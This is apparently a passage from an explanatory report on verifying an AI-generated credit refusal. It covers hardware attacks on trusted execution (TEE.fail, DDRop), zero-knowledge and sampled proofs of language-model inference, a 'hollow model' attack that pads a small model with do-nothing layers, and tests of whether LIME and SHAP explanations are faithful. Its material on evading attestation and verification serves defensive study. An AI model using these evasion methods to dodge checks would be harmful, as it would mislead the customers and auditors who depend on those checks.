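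Other attackers place a small device between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail obtained attestation keys this way, even from fully updated machines. SC Media attributes the attack to researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix. The memory is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same ciphertext, and the attackers use this to extract secrets. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, exploits the same weakness.

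*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) blocks some writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. Encryption doesn't reveal this, because the old data still decrypt correctly. The device used in the attack costs less than 200 dollars, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What failed | Vendors' reply | Source |
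|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Administrator's control of the server | Integrity of running programs on AMD | AMD rated it medium severity and issued updates in July and October 2025 | The Hacker News |
| Fabricked | Control of the motherboard firmware | Memory protection and attestation on AMD | AMD issued firmware updates | Tom's Hardware |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, with equipment costing under 1,000 dollars | Secrecy of attestation keys on Intel and AMD, and through them NVIDIA's GPU protection | Intel and AMD plan no fix | The Hacker News, SC Media |
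| DDRop | Control of the software and brief physical access | Protected virtual machines and attestation on Intel; more limited effects on AMD | Intel and AMD say that physical attacks lie outside their threat models | SC Media |

TEE.fail does the most damage to an assurance pipeline because someone who uses it to steal an attestation key can sign a quote for software that never ran in a protected area, and the signature will pass the verifier's check. According to *TEE Anchor*, fixing the underlying weakness requires changing the processor's encryption hardware, so installing an update won't fix existing servers.

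### When the suspect owns the machine

Excluding physical attacks makes sense if the likely attackers are outsiders. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install the device in the machine itself, so a well-guarded data centre is harder to attack. But the guards work for the machine's owner, so if the bank attests the credit model on its own server, its managers can send a technician to open the case. A quote from that server is good evidence that the run wasn't tampered with by an outsider or by a loan officer who has no access to the machine room, but it is weak evidence against tampering by the bank's management, whom the applicant in file 48,213 suspects. Likewise, a quote from the provider's own server is weak evidence when the bank suspects the provider of substituting the model.

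The bank can improve the evidence by renting the server from a cloud company that has no interest in the dispute. The bank's managers would then need an accomplice in the data centre. The verifier also has to know that the attestation quote came from that data centre, because someone could forge a convincing quote with a key stolen from another machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machine, in addition to the hardware's own evidence.

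A quote can also become less trustworthy over time. If the bank had attested the refusal on an AMD server before the Fabricked updates, a verifier could no longer rule out that whoever controlled the firmware had forged the quote. Updating the server later would not make the old quote trustworthy again. The bank can enter each quote in a log with an outside witness to show that the quote existed before the attack became public, though someone may have known about the attack earlier.

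Even on sound hardware, an attestation quote shows only that one run took place, so a provider that chooses the seed can still generate several letters and pick the one it prefers. If the bank derives the seed from the number on the applicant's receipt, and the quote includes the seed, the provider can no longer do this.

For the credit model, the expert's re-run is better evidence than any attestation quote, because he can do it on his own computer without trusting the bank's hardware. Attestation is more useful for the language model, because the provider keeps its weights secret. But if the provider also owns the machine that runs the model, the bank has to trust that hardware unless it gets a cryptographic proof of the computation.

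## Using cryptographic proofs of a model's computation

A cryptographic proof could let the bank check the provider's work without holding the weights or trusting the machine that ran the model. The provider runs the language model, then computes a proof, a file that anyone can check with a published program. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, contrast this with trusted hardware, which requires the verifier to rely on a chip maker rather than on cryptographic assumptions. However, computing the proof takes far longer than running the model.

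### What the proof claims

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) state the usual claim precisely in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. The verifier accepts exactly when some set of weights matches the published commitment and the declared architecture, using those weights, produces the given output from the given input. For the letter in file 48,213, the claim is that some set of weights matches the commitment the provider published in January, and that the declared architecture with those weights turns the recorded prompt into the recorded text.

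A usable claim needs more detail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai whose claim also fixes the temperature, the random seed and the rule for when the model stops writing. The seed depends on a random number that the client sends, so the provider cannot choose the seed. Without the stopping rule, the start of any valid letter would also be valid, so a provider could cut the letter off before the reasons.

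The bank also has to see the model's whole input. If the provider secretly puts its own instruction in front of the bank's prompt, the proof will be for a different input, and the bank's check will fail. The bank must get the commitment from a public registry or compute it from published weights, because a dishonest provider could supply a commitment to the wrong model.

### How a network becomes a proof

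Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider first converts the model to fixed-point arithmetic. For example, to multiply 0.37 by 1.2, it multiplies 37 by 12 and treats the result, 444, as thousandths. A fixed rule then rounds the result to the precision that the next step uses. In Sable, each weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127 with a separate scale.

The numbers also wrap around at a large prime (2,130,706,433 in Sable), as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 101, then 60 + 60 would give 19, and a dishonest provider could pass off 19 as the correct sum. Solberg therefore sets limits that keep every intermediate result below the prime. For example, a sum of 32,768 products, each of two numbers no larger than 127, stays below 529 million.

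Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1, 3 and 4 and the weights are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 22. The check goes as follows:

1. The provider splits each list in half and draws a straight line from every number in the first half to its partner in the second. The inputs give the lines 2 + *X* and 1 + 3*X*, and the weights give 1 + *X* and 2 + *X*. At *X* = 0 the lines pass through the first half, and at *X* = 1 through the second.
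2. The provider multiplies each input line by its weight line and adds the results, which gives 4 + 10*X* + 4*X*². It sends this polynomial to the verifier. The polynomial is 4 at *X* = 0 and 18 at *X* = 1, and the verifier checks that these add up to 22.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, where the polynomial is 154. At *X* = 5 the lines give the inputs 7 and 16 and the weights 6 and 7. The provider now has to show that 7 × 6 + 16 × 7 = 154, which is a sum of two products instead of four.
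4. They repeat the procedure. The new lines are 7 + 9*X* and 6 + *X*, and their product is 42 + 61*X* + 9*X*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 42 and 112, which add up to 154. The verifier picks 2, where the polynomial is 200.
5. One product is left, 25 × 8 = 200. The verifier gets 25 and 8 from the commitments to the inputs and the weights, and multiplies them.

If the provider had claimed 23, it would have needed a false polynomial in step 2, such as 4 + 11*X* + 4*X*². At *X* = 5 this gives 159, but the true value is 154, so the provider would have to defend a new false number in the next round. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than two points. The provider avoids having to defend another false number only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points, and Sable draws its random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ values. Each doubling of the number of products in the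 sum adds one round, so 32,768 products take 15 rounds.

One sumcheck can cover a whole matrix product, because the verifier can check a random combination of all its entries. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but the provider's extra work in the sumcheck grows only with the number of entries in the two matrices, which is two million.

Other steps, such as the exponentials a language model uses to weigh earlier words, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the provider publishes a table of every valid input and output and proves that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table holds 1, 4 and 9, and the provider looked up 4 twice and 9 once. The verifier picks a random *Z* and checks that

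1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9) = 2/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9).

The left side lists the lookups, and the right side counts how often the provider used each table entry. A false lookup of 5 would add 1/(*Z* − 5) to the left side, which nothing on the right could match. But if the number of these false lookups equals the prime, their sum wraps around to zero and the check misses them. Solberg counts about 720 billion lookups in a proof for 16,384 tokens, over 300 times Sable's prime, so Sable checks them in batches of at most about a billion.

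The commitments are the last part of the proof. To make them, the provider splits the weights into blocks and stores each block in a redundant code, so that changing even one weight changes more than half of the block's stored values. It puts those values in a Merkle tree like the one for the decision log, and Sable's verifier opens the tree at 153 random places. The provider derives each "random" number from a hash of everything in the proof so far, so no verifier has to be present while it works. The bank can therefore keep the proof with the file and let a court's expert check it years later.

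### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. By 2026, several teams had reported much faster provers, though these usually proved different claims. One of these teams, the company Attestable, announced its system in August 2026. It calls its figures alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

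| System | Model and hardware | Reported speed | Are the weights hidden? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters; one A100 | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes | Its developers, quoted by Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, with 124 and 270 million parameters; ordinary processors | Up to 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Xia and colleagues list it as zero-knowledge | Its developers, quoted by Xia and colleagues |
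| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion; one H100 | About 111 tokens a second | Yes | Anthropic, quoted by Solberg |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters; one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No | Solberg, its developer |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B; one H100 | 53 tokens a second | The company describes its proofs as zero-knowledge | A company blog post, quoted by Xia and colleagues |

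These speeds are for different tasks. DeepProve proves a whole generated text. FlashProve processes a 1,024-token passage and, by default, proves only which token the model would pick next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply that has been cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. He developed a competing system, but he also credits FlashProve with hiding the weights, producing smaller proofs and having a computer-checked security argument.

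Solberg compares provers across models by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters times the number of tokens. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of this speedup comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and some from dropping zero knowledge.

At Sable's rate, a record of 1,000 tokens on a 32.5-billion-parameter model would take about 16 to 24 seconds:

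- 32.5 billion parameters × 1,000 tokens × 0.48 picoseconds = 15.6 seconds
- 32.5 billion parameters × 1,000 tokens × 0.75 picoseconds = 24.4 seconds

The true figure is probably higher. Solberg did not time any text shorter than 4,096 tokens, and the lowest rate comes from proving four texts of that length together. Some steps take almost as long for short texts as for long ones. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning, opening the commitments to the weights took almost the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048.

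Even so, the bank could afford the computing. At 16 to 24 seconds each, 100,000 letters a year would keep one GPU busy for 18 to 28 days, which would cost about 1,100 to 1,700 dollars at the rental price that Solberg uses, 2.50 dollars an hour. Storage is more of a problem, because Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 mebibytes, and 100,000 such proofs would fill about 14 terabytes. The provider can avoid this by keeping the prompts, seeds and weights and making a proof only when someone contests a letter. Gong and colleagues describe the same arrangement for audits.

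A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model with Sable's own software. Xia and colleagues explain that proving is slow because the provider has to account for every intermediate number as well as the answer, and encode and hash most of them. The arithmetic also makes little use of the parts of a GPU designed for AI. Proofs of training are slower still. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

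Sable also gradually exposes a provider's secret weights, because each proof reveals a few of the stored values. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct every weight. If the bank received a proof for each of its 400 letters a day, it could reconstruct the whole model in under ten weeks. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. He plans a zero-knowledge version with smaller proofs, but has built only parts of it.

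Some 2026 assessments are less optimistic about overhead. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write that full proofs of machine-learning models still appear infeasible, and give zkLLM's 15 minutes as their example. Sable's figures weaken that argument for a letter that can be delayed by half a minute, but not for a chat service that has to prove every answer with almost no overhead.

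*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring or controlling deployed models and rates their readiness. A method gets the top grade only if a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, so a fast prototype like Sable would not qualify on speed alone. Fifteen of the twenty get that grade, but Ansari finds none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the resources to cheat.

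### When the proved model is not the one that wrote the letter

Floating-point results vary and a proof needs one exact answer, so these systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model. If the floating-point model wrote the letter, the proof may not cover it.

Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual 16-bit model on Wikipedia text. Given the same preceding text, the two picked different next tokens at 13.7% of positions, which would be about 41 positions in a 300-token letter. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit one at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

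Many of these differences are harmless, since two tokens can be almost equally good. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% and the original scored 83.2%. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 88.0% and 88.6%. But a provider cannot produce a proof for a letter that its integer model would not have written, even if the letter is good.

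The provider can close this gap by serving customers with the integer model itself, so that the bank's letters come from the model that the proof describes. Solberg wrote software for this that was slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the model when handling one request at a time, and generated text at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. The bank would have to test the integer model's accuracy before using it. More precise arithmetic would recover about a third of the lost accuracy on Wikipedia text, but Solberg estimates that it would add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

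*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. With tables of 65,536 entries for the non-linear steps, any change in the models' prediction error was too small for Wang to measure. But these tests covered models of up to about a billion parameters, and the proofs covered only much smaller networks. The largest complete layer Wang proved was a sixth as wide as a layer of GPT-2, and the times given for GPT-2 are projections.

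### Proving a random sample of the work

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to integer models altogether. If an honest provider's floating-point answer differs from the integer model's, the provider cannot prove it, and the pattern of missing proofs can leak information about the model's hidden calculations. Song, an independent researcher whose system is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve, leaves the floating-point model as it is and checks a sample of its work:

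1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.
2. It answers the request as usual, while additional software records the numbers that enter and leave each block of the calculation.
3. It commits to this record. A hash of the commitment selects the blocks and tokens to check, so the provider can't choose them.
4. For each selected block, it proves that the recorded output is within rounding error of the correct result for the recorded input.

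Rounding errors do not build up across these checks because each check starts from the recorded input. In Song's tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest results exceeded the tolerance.

The guarantee depends on how much of the computation is wrong. If a share σ is wrong, one random check misses it with probability 1 − σ, and *k* checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, Song sets σ at one half and makes 105 checks in each of three groups, 315 in total. The chance that all 105 checks in a group miss is then 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a provider might make 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a selection of checks that misses the errors. Even then, its chance of success is less than one in a trillion.

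Below the threshold there is no such guarantee. Song acknowledges that, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a group, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. A stricter threshold costs more:

| Share of wrong work that the guarantee covers | Checks needed | Approximate cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
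| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song defends the default by arguing that a provider that wants to save money usually cheats on a large scale. If it sends a request to a smaller model, every block is wrong. Mixing two models token by token would mean keeping both in memory, and would save less than half the cost. This argument is convincing if the bank only wants to know whether it is getting the model it pays for, but it is much less helpful in a dispute about one letter. The default could allow 149 false tokens in a 300-token letter, and it takes only a handful to replace "length of residence" with "existing debts".

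The working system is also at an early stage. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. That run used 153 checks and a seed from outside. Its weaker guarantee allowed up to a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a response that breaks the thresholds. Song has not yet shown that this faster version is zero-knowledge.

### A valid proof from a hollow model

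Even a full proof establishes only that some weights fit the declared architecture, not that they make use of it. Gong and colleagues show how a provider can take a small model, pad it to the size of a large one with weights that do nothing, and commit to the result.

The simplest case follows from the way a language model's layers work. Each layer adds two corrections to its input:

output = input + *A* × *W*₁ + *B* × *W*₂

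Here *A* and *B* are intermediate results, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of weights. If every number in both matrices is zero, the output equals the input. A provider with a 32-layer model can insert 32 such layers and advertise a 64-layer model. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider runs only the 32 real layers. The 64-layer model would have given the same answer, so the provider can produce a valid proof that the answer is the 64-layer model's output. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to make a model wider, in which only a small part of each layer carries information. Neither method requires any training.

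Everything proved here is true, so the proof system has not failed. The mistake is to treat the proof as evidence of how much computing the provider did. Gong and colleagues found that two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, encourage this mistake in their public explanations by listing the model's size among the things such a proof confirms.

The attack needs secret weights, and Gong and colleagues exclude deployments where the weights are public or the proof refers to a known reference model. If the bank uses Sable with the published Qwen2.5-32B, anyone can compute the commitment from the published file, so the provider cannot insert empty layers. If the model is secret, the provider could show the weights to an independent auditor, who would inspect them and confirm that they match the commitment.

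How much this matters to the bank depends on what it uses the proof for. If the bank tested the committed model before signing the contract and was satisfied with the letters, a later proof still shows that each letter came from the model it tested, even if that model is hollow. But if the bank pays by the number of parameters, or relies on test results that the provider published for a different model, the proof does not protect it.

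### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Some protocols keep the commitments but omit most of the proof. In the one Anchuri and colleagues propose, the provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every activation. The verifier then picks a random number in the output and checks that it follows from its inputs. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are 0.5 and 1, the verifier computes the weighted sum, 4, applies the network's non-linear function, and compares the result with the chosen number. The verifier then picks one of the two inputs at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

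Checking a single number in the network would be simpler, but it worked poorly in the paper's experiments. A false output usually differed from the true calculation only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss it. A path from the output to the prompt crosses every layer, including the late ones.

This reduces the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, checking a path always exposed the substitute when the two models behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a record failed. This evidence is experimental and covers only the attacks tested, while the theory covers only a provider that uses a substantially different model. The checks also reveal activations and weights. The protocol is most useful where the verifier can check many answers and a provider is penalized if caught.

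The same team describes another protocol for two competing providers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, a referee searches for the first step where their calculations differ. The referee compares the calculations at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the disagreement, and repeats this until one step is left. For a calculation with a million steps, the referee needs about 20 comparisons and then redoes only that one step. The bank would have to pay both providers for every contested letter and rely on them not having agreed on the same wrong answer.

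Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, try to make verification more efficient in a different way, by building checks on methods designed to keep a customer's data private from the provider. Wang's NanoZK divides the proof by layer, so an auditor with little time can check only some layers. On three models, the half of the layers that most affects the output covered about 10 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than a random half did. Wang warns that a provider that knows which layers the auditor chose can cheat in the others, and that only checking every layer gives the full guarantee.

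A verifier who has the weights can use *TOPLOC*, which compares activations, instead of a proof. It stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the letter needs less than 3 kilobytes, while a Sable proof needs a hundred megabytes or more. Like other activation checks, *TOPLOC* doesn't show that the model wrote the letter.

| What the bank needs | Suitable method | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proof of one letter from an open-weight model | Sable, with the integer model also serving customers | Some accuracy, and storage for large proofs |
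| Proof that keeps the weights secret | FlashProve | Checks on random sampling and on whether the reply is complete |
| Evidence against routine model substitution | Anchuri and colleagues' random paths, or Song's samples | Certainty about individual words |
| A quick check by someone with the weights | *TOPLOC* or a re-run | A guarantee based on cryptography |

For file 48,213, the strongest of these proofs would show that the named model wrote every word of the letter from the prompt it received. But that prompt did not include the trees' calculation, so the letter would still give the wrong reason even though the proof was valid. A provider can prove in the same way that an explanation was calculated correctly, but somebody first has to check whether that kind of explanation reflects what the credit model does.

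## Testing whether an explanation of a prediction is faithful

A bank can already prove that it followed an explanation method correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) did this for LIME, one of the most common methods, and needed at most a minute and a half to generate a zero-knowledge proof for a neural network. The proof would still be valid if LIME gave the wrong reason for the refusal in file 48,213, so even an honest bank has to test its explanations.

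### Faithful to what

The bank's letter about debts is plausible, since it would convince most people, but it is not faithful to what the model computed. A letter citing the applicant's four months at her current address would be more faithful, though she might find it hard to believe.

An explanation should at least account for the score. If the average applicant scores 9% and this one scores 14%, the contributions the explanation assigns to each factor should add up to five percentage points. This is a weak test, because an explanation that wrongly attributed all five points to the applicant's debts would also pass.

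Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ask for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches how the model behaves on cases close to the one being explained. The expert checked this by changing the debt share and then the address. An input can matter a great deal across all applicants but hardly at all for one of them, so the bank can't copy its reasons from a general list of important inputs.

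A stricter standard requires an explanation to match the model's internal steps. For the bank's decision trees, an expert could print every branch the application followed. That explanation would be completely faithful, but the applicant could not use several hundred paths.

Some researchers define faithfulness differently. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines it as closeness to the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome. By that definition, an accurate account of why people default could be faithful even if the bank's model used none of the factors in it. But the European judgment and Regulation B both require a refusal letter to describe the model.

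### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

LIME imitates the complicated model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the application *x* and has the credit model *f* score each copy *z*.
2. It gives each copy a weight, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²). *D* is the copy's distance from the real application, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
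3. It looks for the simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that minimises Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*). The term Ω(*g*) penalises complexity.
4. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds, with 5,000 copies.

The choice of σ can determine the result. Suppose the software makes three copies of file 48,213 that differ only in the time at the address. The model gives 14% at 4 months, 14% at 10 months and 7% at 36 months. If σ is 12 months, the copies have weights of 1, 0.78 and 0.0008, so the last one hardly counts, and the best-fitting straight line falls by 0.01 percentage points a month. If σ is 36 months, the last copy has a weight of 0.45 and the line falls by 0.23 points a month. Over the 32 months from 4 to 36, the first line predicts an improvement of 0.3 points and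 the second 7.3 points.

Trees are especially prone to this because their scores stay flat between cut-off points and jump at them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the user the result. The bank could log that figure with σ.

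SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average. Input *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

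*M* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The formula averages how much input *i* adds to the expected score over every order in which the inputs could become known one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division with three properties: the parts add up to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. With 20 inputs there are over a million groups, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts specific to one type of model.

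A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) asks for the "closest possible world" in which the score is different. For the loan, the bank would search for the altered application *x′* that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) < 8%,

where *d* measures the size of the change. "Had you lived at your address for three years, we would have lent" is such an explanation. Anyone with the model can run *x′* and check it.

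Checking what a counterfactual leaves out is harder. The result depends on *d*, and somebody has to decide whether 32 more months at an address is a larger change than 5,000 euros less debt. The 2017 paper recommends giving several different counterfactuals, because a single one may involve something the applicant can't change. It also warns that *x′* has to be possible, since a search might otherwise produce a counterfactual in which a 25-year-old has held her job for 20 years.

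### Two sets of Shapley values for one applicant

The SHAP formula does not specify how to evaluate a model when only some of its inputs are known. The credit model needs a value in every field, so the software has to fill in the unknown ones, which it can do in two ways.

A model might use only income, *x*₁, so that *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. The second input, *x*₂, is the salary that reaches the applicant's bank account, and it always equals *x*₁. Both inputs are scaled to average 0. An applicant with inputs (1, 1) therefore scores 1, compared with an average score of 0. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) contains almost the same example.

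| Known inputs | Expected score if the software breaks the correlation | Expected score if it keeps the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. With *x*₂ = 1, the software can break the correlation by drawing *x*₁ from all applicants, whose average *x*₁ is 0, or keep it by drawing *x*₁ only from applicants with *x*₂ = 1, all of whom have *x*₁ = 1.

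An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can become known. If the correlation between them is broken, *x*₁ adds 1 in either order and *x*₂ adds nothing, so their values are 1 and 0. If the correlation is kept, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of one half.

Researchers call the values 1 and 0 interventional, and they show which inputs the model uses. The values of one half are called conditional (or observational), and they measure how much each input reveals about the score. Someone who learns that *x*₂ is 1 can infer that the score is 1, even though the model never reads *x*₂.

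A refusal notice should use the interventional values, because a notice that cited *x*₂ would name a factor the bank didn't score. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and tested it on data from LendingClub, a lending website. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the test favoured that ranking, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is exactly the change that results from setting the input to its average.

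Conditional values can show an auditor when a model receives information about a feature indirectly, through correlated inputs. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of the inputs to a model that predicts deaths, the index still received conditional importance because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. If *x*₂ in the loan case were nationality, its share of one half would show the auditor that the income field gives the model information about nationality.

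Interventional values also have a weakness, because the software scores applicants who can't exist, such as one with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. Suppose training had produced *f* = 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ instead. Every real applicant would get the same score as before, since *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal, but the interventional values would be 11 and −10. These values describe the program correctly but would make no sense in a letter. The bank can avoid this by merging inputs that measure nearly the same thing before training the model.

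Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but estimated them by assuming that the inputs are independent, which gives interventional values instead. Janzing and colleagues argue that the estimate was right and the definition wrong, and mention that SHAP's program for trees has since changed accordingly. Two versions of the same software may therefore give different reasons for the same refusal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, including how the method treats absent inputs and what it compares the case with.

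### What the tests measure

In a deletion test, the tester replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with neutral values, such as averages, and measures how far the score moves. An insertion test starts from neutral values and puts the real ones back. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure of this type called Faithfulness Estimate, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each input's claimed importance with the change in the prediction. The letter in file 48,213 would do badly on these tests because the address it omits moves the score far more than the debts it cites.

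Deleting one input at a time misses reasons that are each enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income or who has spent less than two years at their address. An applicant who meets both conditions is still refused when the tester deletes either value, so both seem irrelevant. The values substituted for deleted ones can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the score may then change because the input is unusual.

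Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with strange inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they took the inputs that a method ranked highest, removed them from all the data, and trained a new model on what was left. They did this five times for each method and each share of inputs removed. If the new models are much less accurate, the method has found inputs that matter. When the 2021 paper applied ROAR to small photographs, three methods, including a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, ranked the pixels so poorly that accuracy didn't fall much until 70% of them were gone.

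Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which required 120 trainings, and had to leave out the large image dataset ImageNet. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the more basic objection that ROAR measures a series of new models, not the one that made the decision. In the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, the correct explanation names *x*₁ alone. If the tester removes *x*₁ and retrains, the new model uses *x*₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that, on images, the test has a persistent bias linked to how blurry an explanation is.

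In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a prediction, depend on the model at all. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, all together or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that didn't depend on the weights, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images specially built to contain several objects. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the model, and passing shows only that its output changes with the model.

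Trees have no layers of weights, but the bank can run a similar test on its letters. It could swap in a deliberately different credit model that also refuses the applicant, then have the language model draft the letter again. The language model receives no information about the trees, so the swap shouldn't change the letter, which would show the bank that its letters don't explain its decisions.

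The easiest test is to repeat the explanation and see whether it changes. LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs can give different reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it fairly robust to this because nearby copies count for more, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's sources of uncertainty are too important to overlook. If the reasons change from run to run, the bank shouldn't use the reasons from any single run in a letter. Stable reasons can still be wrong, since a program that gave debts as the reason for every refusal would produce the same explanation each time.

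Testers can also build data or a model for which they know what matters, and check whether the explanation identifies it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies this to language models that explain tree-based classifiers with the help of analysis tools. For each of three datasets, the researchers removed the most important input and retrained the classifier. In German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, that input was the loan amount. General knowledge still suggests that the loan amount matters, but the new classifier can't use it. An explanation that mentions it anyway is a guess based on what usually matters, like the bank's explanation in file 48,213.

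This kind of planting shows only what the model can't have used. If the testers instead invent data in which income determines default, they know the rule behind the data, but a model trained on the data may rely on something correlated with income. An explanation that correctly reports this would look wrong.

Recent comparisons have not identified a single best explanation method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested methods on synthetic data with known answers and on two public datasets about income and credit, and found that none was best throughout. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranked methods by ten fidelity measures on twelve tasks. One simple method, which removes inputs and records how the prediction changes, had an average rank between 3.5 and 8.5 on the six tasks where it was tried. The paper's own method learns from explanations filtered with ten such measures, so its results may partly reflect training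 toward the kind of measures used to test it.

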